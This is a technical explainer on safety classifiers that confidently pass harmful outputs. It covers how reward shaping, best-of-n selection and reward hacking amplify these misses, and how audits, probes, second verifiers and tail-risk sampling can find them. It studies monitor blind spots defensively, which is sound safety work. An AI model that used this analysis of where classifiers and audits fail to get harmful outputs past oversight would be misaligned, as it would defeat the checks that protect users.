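Squashing gives up a possible large improvement when the misses score slightly lower than harmless outputs, but it prevents a disaster when they score slightly higher. Overoptimization makes the second case more likely over time, because training pushes the generator toward whatever the reward model overrates. This favors squashing in long runs, unless the developer has checked how known misses score.

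Much of the danger in the last column comes from the helpfulness score, which the example leaves untransformed. Wang and colleagues squash both rewards. If the harmless outputs are at the helpfulness reference and the misses are 2 points above it, the transformed difference is 0.57 and the harmful share is 1.7% instead of 23%. Bounding the reward that competes with safety therefore protects against misses, but bounding the safety reward removes the little resistance to them that remained.

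The training algorithm can also undo a developer's choice to squash the rewards. With two outputs per group, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so squashing has no effect unless rounding makes the rewards equal. In larger groups, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which enlarges the differences again when all the outputs are on the flat part of the squashing curve.

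## What changes when the verifier only selects among samples

Best-of-n selection returns the highest-scoring of n finished outputs. It uses no gradient, so the classifier's near-certainty cannot weaken it the way it weakens guidance. The result depends only on how the classifier ranks the outputs and, when n is large, almost entirely on the top of that ranking. Harmful outputs that the classifier confidently scores as safe can therefore make up most of what selection returns if they rank just above the harmless ones, though they do little damage if they rank just below.

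### Why squashing the scores makes no difference

Suppose three outputs have logits of 2, 8 and 10. The sigmoid turns these into 0.88, 0.9997 and 0.99995, and the third output still scores highest. Any strictly increasing function preserves the order, so a developer can select by the logit, p or log p and get the same output. Temperature scaling can greatly change the strength of guidance, but it doesn't change which sample is selected.

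Rounding is an exception because, in 16-bit arithmetic, logits of 9 and 12 both give a p of exactly 1, so the two outputs tie. Programs often return the first of the tied outputs, which is effectively a random choice because the samples arrive in random order.

As in training, squashing matters when a developer adds the safety score to another score. With log p(safe) as the safety score, the output at logit 8 beats the one at logit 10 if its helpfulness score is 0.001 higher. With the raw logit, its helpfulness score would have to be more than 2 points higher.

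### Ties and narrow wins

In the running example, 90% of the generator's outputs are harmless, 9.5% are harmful outputs that the classifier recognizes, and 0.5% are harmful outputs that it confidently rates as harmless.

If the misses tie with the harmless outputs, the selected output is almost always a random draw from these two groups. It is harmful 0.55% of the time, the same share as under ideal guidance. Selection practically reaches this share at n = 4, and more samples make practically no difference. The share is the same if the misses instead have distinct scores spread evenly among those of the harmless outputs.

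If the misses score just above every harmless output, a single miss among the n samples is enough to win. The probability of this is

1 − 0.995^n

or 4.9% at n = 10 and 39% at n = 100. The size of the gap is irrelevant, so a difference in the fifth decimal place does as much damage as a difference of ten logits. The table shows the total share of harmful winners, including recognized harmful outputs, which can win only when the sample contains nothing better.

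| Rank of the misses | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below every harmless output | 10% | 0.1% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Tied with the harmless outputs | 10% | 0.64% | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Just above every harmless output | 10% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |

When the misses rank highest, drawing three samples works best. With 22 or more, selection returns harmful outputs more often than the generator does on its own. Rounding the scores could help here by turning the misses' narrow wins into ties. But if the developer breaks ties by helpfulness and the misses are more helpful, they will still be selected.

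The danger hardly shows up in ordinary ranking measures. Even when the harmful outputs it misses are ranked at the very top, the classifier ranks the harmless output higher in 95% of pairs of one harmless and one harmful output.

### Quality at each rank

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a general formula for the expected quality of the winner. Let u be an output's score percentile among everything the generator could produce for a prompt, written as a number from 0 to 1. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of the outputs at that percentile. The expected quality of the winner is then

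V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

The weight n × u^(n−1) is the derivative of u^n, the probability that all n samples, and therefore the winner, fall below percentile u. At n = 64, the winner falls below the 99th percentile with probability 0.99^64, or about 0.53. Nearly half of the winners therefore come from the top 1% of outputs, compared with about 10% at n = 10.

In the running example, let harmless outputs have quality 1 and harmful ones quality 0. If the misses rank highest, Q is 0 up to u = 0.095, 1 from there to 0.995, and 0 above that. The formula gives V(n) = 0.995^n − 0.095^n, which agrees with the last row of the table. The weight never exceeds n, so selection can make any group of outputs at most n times as common.

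One more sample changes the result only if it beats the current best. Gui and colleagues show that its expected benefit depends mainly on how Q changes near u = n / (n + 1). The winner's quality can decline only if Q declines somewhere, and where Q declines determines the n at which the decline starts to matter. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, so does V. The developer can then stop at the first n where another sample doesn't help.

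Gui and colleagues use *tail calibration* to mean the relation between rank and true quality among the highest-scoring outputs. They measure it as the average quality of these outputs minus the average quality of all outputs. A negative value means the top-ranked outputs are worse than average. Unlike the expected calibration error, this measure does not depend on the stated confidence and stays the same when a developer rescales the scores.

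### How scoring errors behave at the extremes

Whether quality falls among the highest-scoring outputs depends on the verifier's errors. Gui and colleagues study a model in which the score is the true quality, which has a fixed maximum, plus an independent random error. An output with an extremely high score may be very good, or it may have a very large error in its favor. The faster the probability of an error falls as its size grows, the more likely the output is to be good.

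- With Gaussian errors, which follow a bell curve, each additional unit of error is rarer by an ever larger factor. A good output needs a smaller error to reach a given score, so the very highest scores belong almost entirely to the best outputs. V keeps rising, though slowly.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, each additional unit of error is rarer by the same factor, and V levels off. If 90% of outputs are safe, being safe adds 1 to the score and the errors have scale 1, the odds of safety rise from 9 to about 24. The harmful share then settles at 3.9%.
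- With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student's t distribution, another unit of error makes almost no difference at the extremes. The highest scores carry no information about quality, so V eventually returns to the average of unselected outputs.

These results assume the errors are equally large for good and bad outputs. If the errors vary more for bad outputs, even Gaussian errors can make selection worse than choosing at random. In one simulation with such errors, the verifier ranked about 83% of pairs correctly, but quality still fell as the number of samples n grew.

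Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If both groups have Gaussian scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores grows roughly as μ + σ√(2 ln n). The means therefore matter most at small n and the spreads at large n. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the wider spread, the two maxima meet at about

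n* = exp((μ_correct − μ_wrong)² / (2 × (σ_wrong − σ_correct)²))

On grade-school math problems, one small reward model gave correct answers a mean score of 4.2 with a variance of 1.9, and wrong answers a mean of 1.1 with a variance of 5.3. These figures put n* at about 280, but the estimate is rough because the scores were not exactly Gaussian and their spread differs between problems.

Harmful outputs are likely to have widely spread safety scores, because a classifier scores most of them very low but gives very high scores to the ones it confidently mistakes for safe.

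### What a pool of outputs can show

A developer who has scored and labeled K outputs for each prompt can estimate V for every n up to K, but not for larger n. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful and outranks everything else. Best-of-32 returns such an output 0.3% of the time, while best-of-10,000 returns one 63% of the time.

Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top share δ of outputs can change V(n) by at most n × δ times the range of quality. For any curve measured up to K, there is another that is practically identical up to K but later falls back to the average. In one of their simulations, for example, the errors follow a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, so V must eventually return to the average, but it was still highest at n = 512, the largest number they tried.

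### Failures on real outputs

Gui and colleagues looked for failures of 13 reward models in public data with 32 responses per prompt. The data included five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, the four highest-scoring responses were correct less often than the average response. All six involved the coding test MBPP+.

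Only one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, showed a clear rise and fall in accuracy, like the overoptimization curves for average quality. The accuracy of its selections peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three other models, selection reduced accuracy from the start, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

The researchers also generated 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics tests and scored them with four reward models. No reward model given both the question and the answer produced a reliable decline in accuracy as n, the number of answers it chose from, increased. One did when it received only the answer, with accuracy peaking at n = 4 and falling 6.0 points by n = 256. The decline did not recur when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual chat format, so the changed format may have contributed.

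Failures in these tests were therefore rare, but the tests measured correctness, not safety. They also used only 32 responses per prompt, too few to reveal a problem confined to the top 1% of outputs.

Yano and colleagues used much larger pools, with 10,000 responses to each problem. When a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters selected the response, overall accuracy rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192. On the problems where reward hacking occurred, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. A fall is expected on these problems because they were identified by their failure, but it is not visible in the average over all problems.

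### Selecting robot actions

The closest experiment to safety selection involves a simulated robot. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. At each decision, the model proposed n short sequences of actions. A verifier simulated each sequence and summed equally weighted scores for safety and task progress. The researchers deliberately added errors to the verifier, such as noise in the predicted positions of objects or an arm that responded too strongly to commands.

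In the hardest human-safety tasks with the over-responsive arm, the robot completed the task safely in 82% of episodes at n = 30 and 70% at n = 75. Safety violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so there were six fewer safe completions and four more episodes with violations. The researchers also chose this group because it showed the effect strongly.

Over all 60 test cases, selection with the faulty verifiers still helped a little, but a perfect verifier helped much more.

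| Verifier | Safe completion, n = 1 | Safe completion, n = 75 | Violations, n = 1 | Violations, n = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With errors | 43.8% | 47.0% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Perfect | 43.8% | 49.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% |

Khattar and colleagues then separated two kinds of unsafe choice. In some cases the verifier predicted a violation, but the task score outweighed the penalty. In others the verifier wrongly predicted no violation, so the action was a false negative with the best possible safety score.

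To isolate the false negatives, the researchers discarded every action that the verifier predicted to be unsafe and chose the remaining action with the highest task score. In tests with position noise, the number of decisions that led to a missed unsafe action rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. All the remaining actions tied on safety, so the choice depended only on the task score, which was often highest for an unsafe action. Part of the increase may instead occur because the count leaves out decisions where no action looked safe, and these become rarer as n grows.

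### Hedging, pessimism and caps

The simplest remedy is to limit n. Gui and colleagues tested this on their public data, choosing a cap on half of the prompts and measuring its effect on the other half. They applied a cap only if tail calibration was negative. Compared with always using 32 samples, accuracy rose by 0.85 percentage points over all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points on the six problematic ones. Tail calibration predicted well where a cap would help, but the share of correctly ranked pairs did almost as well.

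**Hedged selection.** Another approach is to choose randomly among the high-scoring outputs instead of always taking the top one. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study soft best-of-n, which returns output i with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). A λ of 0 gives a uniformly random choice, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of samples at random. Their tuning method, HedgeTune, chooses λ or the number of samples using a set of outputs whose true quality is known.

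In one test, the relation between score and true quality was reversed for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. When n was about 50 or more, well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

The theorem HedgeTune relies on is too general. It states that, for any bounded measure of quality, the outcome has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. Suppose outputs are harmful below the 50th percentile, safe from there to the 99th, harmful again up to the 99.99th, and safe above that. The share of selected outputs that are safe rises to 93% at n = 6, falls below 6% near n = 460, and then climbs toward 100%. Gui and colleagues' result allows for this, because V can have as many turning points as Q.

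Soft selection gave modest improvements in the robot study. With the over-responsive arm and n = 75, the best setting raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and lowered violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. The best λ varied with the type of error, and the gains were smaller with position noise.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) proves that the loss from best-of-n can grow in proportion to √n × ε, where ε² is the mean squared error of the scores. The paper's alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, weights each output by how far its score exceeds a cutoff and gives outputs below the cutoff no weight. This keeps the selected outputs closer to what the generator normally produces. The method's guarantee does not weaken as n grows.

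The comparison of ordinary best-of-n with the pessimistic method used up to 8,192 samples per problem. With the weakest reward model on grade-school mathematics, ordinary best-of-n reduced the generator's accuracy by 5.6% in relative terms, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With better reward models the two performed similarly, and many of the differences were not statistically significant.

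Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, criticize that method as too conservative because it penalizes all unusual outputs alike. Their method lowers each output's score according to how unfamiliar it looks. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error marks an unfamiliar response, and they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. The table shows accuracy at n = 512.

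| Selection by | Grade-school math | BigBench-Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 71.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 22.1% |

On the harder reasoning test, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best. The penalty also favors responses in the usual format, which may explain part of the gain. In one of the paper's examples, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and did not follow the required answer format.

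Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety but tested it only on reasoning. It could catch harmful outputs that the classifier misses because they are unfamiliar. But it would only slightly penalize a harmful output that resembles the generator's typical responses.

**Stopping without labels.** Yano and colleagues use only the scores to decide when to stop sampling. They fit two Gaussian curves to the scores for a problem, assume the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers, and estimate n*. On the problems with reward hacking, the method raised accuracy at n = 8,192 from 3.7% to 7.9%, and it used 28% fewer samples overall. In the running example, however, the misses would fall under the higher curve with the harmless outputs, so the method would treat them as safe.

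The next table shows the main remedies applied to the running example. Here the misses score just above every harmless output, and both groups have a p above 0.9999.

| Selection rule | Harmful share |
|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 39% |
| Soft selection by percentile, best λ, many samples | 2.9% |
| Best of 3 | 1.6% |
| Soft selection by p, λ = 10, n = 100 | 0.55% |
| InferenceTimePessimism by p, n = 100 | 0.55% |

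Saturation helps the two rules that use p, because those rules treat nearly equal probabilities almost as ties. Converting the scores to percentiles, as HedgeTune does, spreads them out again and restores some of the misses' advantage. A developer who knew from labeled examples that the misses ranked highest could return the tenth-highest-scoring of 100 outputs and reduce the harmful share almost to zero.

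## How oversight could find what the classifier missed

Many remedies for confident false negatives depend on having examples of them. A developer who knows how the classifier scores its misses can decide whether to steer by the raw logit or squash a reward, and how many samples to draw in best-of-n selection. To collect examples, someone or something other than the classifier has to judge outputs that the classifier passed. Misses are rare among these outputs, so the amount of checking needed to find them depends mostly on how the developer selects outputs to check.

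### What the system's logs contain

A steering program can log the classifier's confidence and the size of the correction at every step. If a harmless output ends at a logit of 10, the last entry shows a confidence p of 0.99995 and a gradient factor of 0.000045. A harmful output at the same logit produces the same entry, so an alarm based on these numbers can't distinguish the two.

Earlier log entries can be more useful. If an output scored as harmful halfway through sampling and as almost certainly safe at the end, steering may have removed the harm or found a harmful version that fools the classifier. Reviewers can't tell which from the log alone, but they have a reason to check that output. They would have no such reason to check a harmful output that scored as safe from the start.

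The classifier's internal representations can reveal errors that its final score does not. In one test with Llama Guard 3, Sandoval and Topcu caught 70% of the missed unsafe content with a probe that read these representations, compared with 22% for a probe that read only the confidence score. In another test with the same classifier, the figures were 35% and 10%. Such a probe must be trained on labeled outputs, so an audit is still needed. In 13 of 100 trial runs, the researchers used up all their data before the probe met their standard for deployment.

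### Reviewing only what the classifier flags

A common way to save reviewers' time is to show them only the cases that a model flags or is unsure about. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a photo that may or may not show a cat, which a person checks only if the model is uncertain. Reviewers then find errors near the threshold but miss those the model makes with confidence.

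Medical researchers call the resulting distortion partial verification bias. Patients who test positive on a screening test usually go on to a definitive one, such as a biopsy, while most of those who test negative do not. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. Verifying only the positive cases makes a test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, look too high.

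The next table applies this to the running example, scaled up to 100,000 unsteered outputs. Reviewers check every flagged output and nothing else.

| Classifier's verdict | Outputs | Reviewed | Harmful outputs found | Harmful outputs in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Passed | 90,500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The classifier's true sensitivity is 95%, but the review records put it at 100% because they include only the 9,500 harmful outputs it flagged. Steering makes the records even less informative. Ideal guidance removes the outputs the classifier would have flagged, so reviewers have nothing to check, even though 0.55% of what users receive is harmful.

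Machine-learning researchers call the same difficulty the selective labels problem, a term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates it with small loans. A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if a loan officer approves the loan, so the records can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. One cautious response is to calculate the result twice, first assuming that every unobserved case would have turned out badly, then that every one would have turned out well. For the table above, this puts the classifier's sensitivity between 9.5% and 100%.

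The gap also affects the next classifier's training data. If the developer trains only on reviewed outputs, the data won't include the misses. If the developer instead labels every unreviewed output "safe", 500 harmful outputs will be mislabeled, and training will raise their logits further.

User complaints reveal some of the harmful outputs that the classifier missed, but they are also a biased sample. Suppose the classifier passed 500 harmful outputs and 90,000 harmless ones, and users report 20% of the harmful outputs and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers receive 100 harmful and 90 harmless outputs. Harmful outputs make up 53% of those reported and 0.44% of the rest, which still include 400 misses. Users who asked for the harmful content have little reason to report it.

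Training on such a sample can be worse than useless. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found this in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* with models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs). Doctors can confirm a blocked heart artery only in patients they choose to test invasively. A patient with a normal ECG usually gets that test only if something else is alarming, such as symptoms or a blood result. A normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease among tested patients, and a model trained on them may learn to treat a normal ECG as a sign of disease.

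Three models trained this way did well on tested patients, with AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770. (AUROC is the share of pairs of one ill and one healthy patient that a model ranks correctly, and 0.5 is chance.) On untested patients they scored between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than chance. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had to judge performance on untested patients by later heart attacks, deaths and similar events instead of a diagnosis. But models trained only on conditions visible in an ECG still scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on those events, so the different measure can't explain the whole drop. A safety classifier retrained on user complaints could go wrong in the same way if innocent-looking outputs reach reviewers mainly when they are harmful.

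### Random audits

The most direct remedy is to draw passed outputs at random and have people check them. If a share r of these outputs is harmful, the probability that n checks find no harm is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If an audit finds no harm in n checks, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harmful share is below about 3/n. The table shows how long the checks take at one minute each.

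| Harmful share to rule out | Checks needed, with no harm found | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5,000 |

In the running example, 600 checks would find 3.3 misses on average. There is a 3.6% chance that they would find none, in which case the developer would report a harmful share below 0.5% when the true share is 0.55%. For a service that produces 10 million outputs a day, even the last row of the table allows up to 100 harmful outputs a day.

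An audit that does find misses can also correct the classifier's sensitivity, using a method that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains the idea: take the share of cases with the condition among those someone verified, and apply it to the unverified cases with the same test result. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 of the 90,500 passed outputs and find 11 misses. Scaled up, that makes 498 misses, and the estimated sensitivity is

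9,500 / (9,500 + 498) = 95.0%

Without the scaling, the records would show 9,500 detections and 11 misses, a sensitivity of 99.9%.

The correction is unreliable when an audit finds only a few misses. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical cancer screening of 500 people. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan appears to detect 91% of cancers, but the corrected figure is 57%. The corrected figure depends on five cancers found among 40 people with normal scans. It would be 77% with two such cancers and 87% with one. They also simulated screening 5,000 people with a test whose true AUROC was 0.750. When only 10% of the people also had the definitive test, the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860.

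A small safety audit has the same problem. With 200 checks in the running example, the estimated sensitivity is 100% if the audit finds no misses, 95.5% if it finds one, 91.3% if it finds two and 87.5% if it finds three. All four results are quite likely, since the expected number of misses found is 1.1.

The method of Begg and Greenes also assumes that only the classifier's verdict influences which outputs people check. A random audit meets this condition, but a set of user complaints doesn't. Of the outputs users complained about, 53% were harmful, and applying that rate to all the passed outputs would give about 48,000 misses instead of 500.

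Reviewers make mistakes as well, and for rare harms the false alarms matter most. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the daily audits at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform. If θ is the true harmful share, r now stands for the share of harmful items that a reviewer recognizes, and f is the share of harmless items that the reviewer wrongly calls harmful, the measured share is

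rθ + f(1 − θ)

With θ at 0.55%, r at 90% and f at 1%, the audit's measured share is 1.5%, nearly three times the true share. A developer who knows r and f can recover the true share by subtracting f from the measured share and dividing by r − f. But estimating an f well below 1% takes thousands of separate labels, and no correction can recover a kind of harm that the reviewers' instructions leave out.

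Pinterest has a language model label the images and text, and compares its labels with those of human experts. This made labeling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review alone. The savings make larger audits affordable, but the audits can find harms the classifier missed only if the labeling model doesn't miss them too.

### Weighted audits

A developer can find more misses for the same money by checking suspicious outputs more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. Suppose there are N passed outputs and each draw picks output j with probability dⱼ. If a drawn output is harmful, it counts as 1 / (N × dⱼ), and if it is harmless, it counts as zero. The expected value of one draw is

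Σⱼ dⱼ × yⱼ / (N × dⱼ) = Σⱼ yⱼ / N

where yⱼ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The drawing probabilities cancel, so the average over many draws is an unbiased estimate of the harmful share, however well or badly the developer chose them. The only requirement is that every output that might be harmful has some chance of selection.

In an earlier example, an imperfect signal marked 5,000 of the 90,500 passed outputs as suspicious. Those 5,000 contained 400 of the 500 misses. The table compares 600 random checks of all passed outputs with 300 checks each of the marked and unmarked outputs.

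| | Random audit | Suspicious outputs | Other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Misses found, on average | 3.3 | 24 | 0.35 |
| Outputs that each find stands for | 151 | 17 | 285 |
| Estimated misses, on average | 500 | 400 | 100 |

The weighted audit finds about seven times as many misses as a random audit, which helps a lot if the developer wants examples for retraining. The estimate of the total improves less, with its standard error falling from about 274 misses to 186. A random audit would need about 1,300 checks to match that. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unsuspicious group, where the audit has a 70% chance of finding no misses and each miss it does find adds 285 to the estimate.

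Dobi and colleagues set the drawing probability in proportion to

views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. Its exponent γ controls how strongly the audit favors risky items, and ν does the same for widely viewed ones. Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε gives every item a chance of being sampled, including those with no score. A change in the safety models can widen the margin of error, but it doesn't bias the estimate.

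If the risk score is the steering classifier's own probability of harm, the audit is least likely to draw the confident misses. With ε at 0.001, an output at a logit of 10 has a weight of about 0.001 and a borderline output has a weight of 0.5, so the audit draws the borderline one about 480 times as often. The estimate stays unbiased but becomes very noisy. The audit would direct its checks better with a signal from outside the classifier's final score, such as a probe on its internal representations, a second model or a large correction early in sampling.

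### Searching for confident errors

A developer who cares more about what kinds of output the classifier misses than about how many it misses can ask people to look for them. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), paid online workers to find web pages that would fool classifiers for hate speech and adult content. They did this because random checks find misses slowly. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier misses 5% of those pages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, reviewers have to read about 20,000 pages to find one miss. About 1,000 of the pages they read would be harmless ones that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

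In the first version of the task, workers had to wait for human judges to tell them whether they had succeeded, so the researchers added an instant result from the classifier. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged, because these were much easier to find than harmful pages that it passed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final design had a separate task for harmful pages that the classifier passed, and it tied payment to the classifier's confidence, with up to 50 cents for an error made with full confidence.

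The comparison was an ordinary audit that sampled equally from every level of confidence.

| Classifier | Errors among workers' submissions | Errors in the ordinary audit |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | More than 25% | 16% |

A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the ordinary audit were pages it had nearly classified correctly. The confident errors also followed patterns, so a new model trained on some of them could classify others correctly, but it did poorly on errors from the ordinary audit. Because the workers chose what to submit, these percentages don't measure how common such pages are, and the workers could find only the kinds of errors they thought to look for.

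Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automate the choice of what to check. Their method first collects the outputs that a classifier confidently assigned to the class of interest, here "safe". It sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, a setting that statisticians call a multi-armed bandit. After one check in each group, the next check always goes to the group with the highest value of

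average reward so far + bonus for uncertainty

A person labels one output from that group, and the reward is 1 for a confident error, minus a penalty for the labeling. The bonus is large for groups with few checks, so a group isn't ruled out if its first checks find no confident errors. Each check removes an output, so a group can run out of errors, and the method gives older results less weight as the group shrinks.

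In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to tell cats from dogs using only black dogs and cats of other colors. The classifier then confidently labeled white dogs as cats. The search repeatedly checked images from groups of white Chihuahuas and brown dogs, and checked fewer white cats, which had appeared in the training data. Of all the strategies tested on these images, the search came closest to the best possible sequence of checks. On a set of product reviews, one standard bandit algorithm did slightly better.

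The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features can tell the clusters apart. The first assumption held reasonably well in the experiments. Errors were more concentrated than they would be in random groups of the same sizes, with 32% to 37% lower entropy across groups. But in three of the four datasets, the researchers had removed whole kinds of example from the training data, which makes clustered errors more likely. If a harm depends on something the features don't describe, the search is no better than chance.

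The number of checks is another limit. The experiments had a budget of 20% of all the outputs in the search, which would be 18,100 checks in the running example. They also counted any confidence above 0.65 as high, whereas a safety developer would look above 0.99, where errors should be rarer. Suppose the passed outputs form 90 groups of about 1,000, and a quarter of the outputs in one group are misses. The first round checks one output per group, 90 in total, so it has only a 25% chance of finding a miss in that group.

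*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two kinds of search. An algorithm learns simple rules that approximate how the classifier reaches its confident predictions, and people then use one rule at a time to look for mistakes. For a nudity detector, one rule might be that a picture without bare skin is safe. A person given that rule could look for violent pictures that show no bare skin.

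### A second verifier

A second model can check every output the classifier passed, which people can't. It helps less the more it repeats the first classifier's mistakes. Suppose a second classifier also misses 5% of harmful outputs overall. The table shows how many of the first classifier's 500 misses it would find, depending on how many it also misses.

| Share of the first classifier's misses that the second repeats | Misses found | Harmful share after removing them |
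|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 475 | 0.03% |
| 50% | 250 | 0.28% |
| 90% | 50 | 0.50% |

The same arithmetic limits ensembles of reward models. Shared errors are also hard to notice from the two classifiers' results. If their errors were independent, a developer could estimate the total number of harmful outputs by multiplying the number each classifier detected and dividing by the number both detected. In the first row, this gives 9,500 × 9,500 / 9,025 = 10,000, which is correct. In the last row, each classifier still detects 9,500 harmful outputs, but 9,450 of these are detected by both, so the estimate is about 9,550. The developer would conclude that the first classifier misses about 50 harmful outputs, when it misses 500.

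Evidence from language models suggests that shared errors are normal. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared five automatic graders. Three were language models that can reason before giving a verdict, and two were "decision models", which return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The two kinds shared many errors, although the researchers had expected such different designs to fail in different places. When one of the decision models made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

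Passing the decision models' uncertain cases to a language model therefore saved money but added little accuracy. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, it gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single grader, and more expensive language models did no better. The tasks were grading essays, dialogues and answers, mostly for quality, so the percentages may differ on safety tasks. Some of the shared "errors" may also be mistakes in the human labels.

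It is less clear whether using a model from a different developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models answer questions, those from the same developer or with the same base architecture share more errors than other models do. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models on judging which of two answers is better, a task closer to oversight, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The 2026 paper proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges whose errors are known to overlap.

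Better models may not solve the problem either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, even after adjusting for accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. The paper warns that developers may rely more on AI oversight just as models' blind spots become more alike and harder to detect.

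A second verifier's training data probably matters more than its architecture. Two nudity detectors trained on the same labels won't learn to recognize a beating, even if their architectures differ. A verifier trained on another definition of harm, or one that examines the prompt as well as the output, is more likely to fail on different cases. The developer can test this by giving it cases the first classifier is known to have missed and counting how many it also misses.

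A verifier can help direct an audit even if its errors are heavily correlated with the classifier's. Suppose it also misses 90% of the harmful outputs that the classifier missed, and flags 2% of the harmless ones. It then flags 1,850 of the passed outputs, of which 50, or 2.7%, are harmful. Reviewers checking these find misses about five times as often as in a random audit. The other 450 misses are among the unflagged outputs, so reviewers have to check some of those too.

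### Estimating very rare harms

For harms much rarer than one in 10,000, random checks are impractical even with a cheap automatic judge. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful outputs more often. They then reweight the results, much as in a weighted audit:

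estimated probability of harm = average of h(x) × P_original(x) / P_altered(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge considers output x harmful and 0 otherwise, and the P's are the probabilities that the two models assign to x. Suppose the original model answers a certain prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times, and the altered model makes each of those answers 1,000 times as likely. In 500 samples, the original model would produce 0.05 harmful answers on average, and the altered model would produce 50. Each of the 50 is weighted by 1/1,000, so the estimate is (50 × 1/1,000) / 500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

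The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works best when the altered model stays close to the original, so the researchers blend the two and search for the mixture that gives the steadiest estimates. If the altered model rarely produces a kind of harm that the original does produce, an estimate from a small sample will probably be too low.

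Their measurements also show how much testing each prompt only once can miss. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74.0% when they drew 10,000 answers per request. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will behave with real users.

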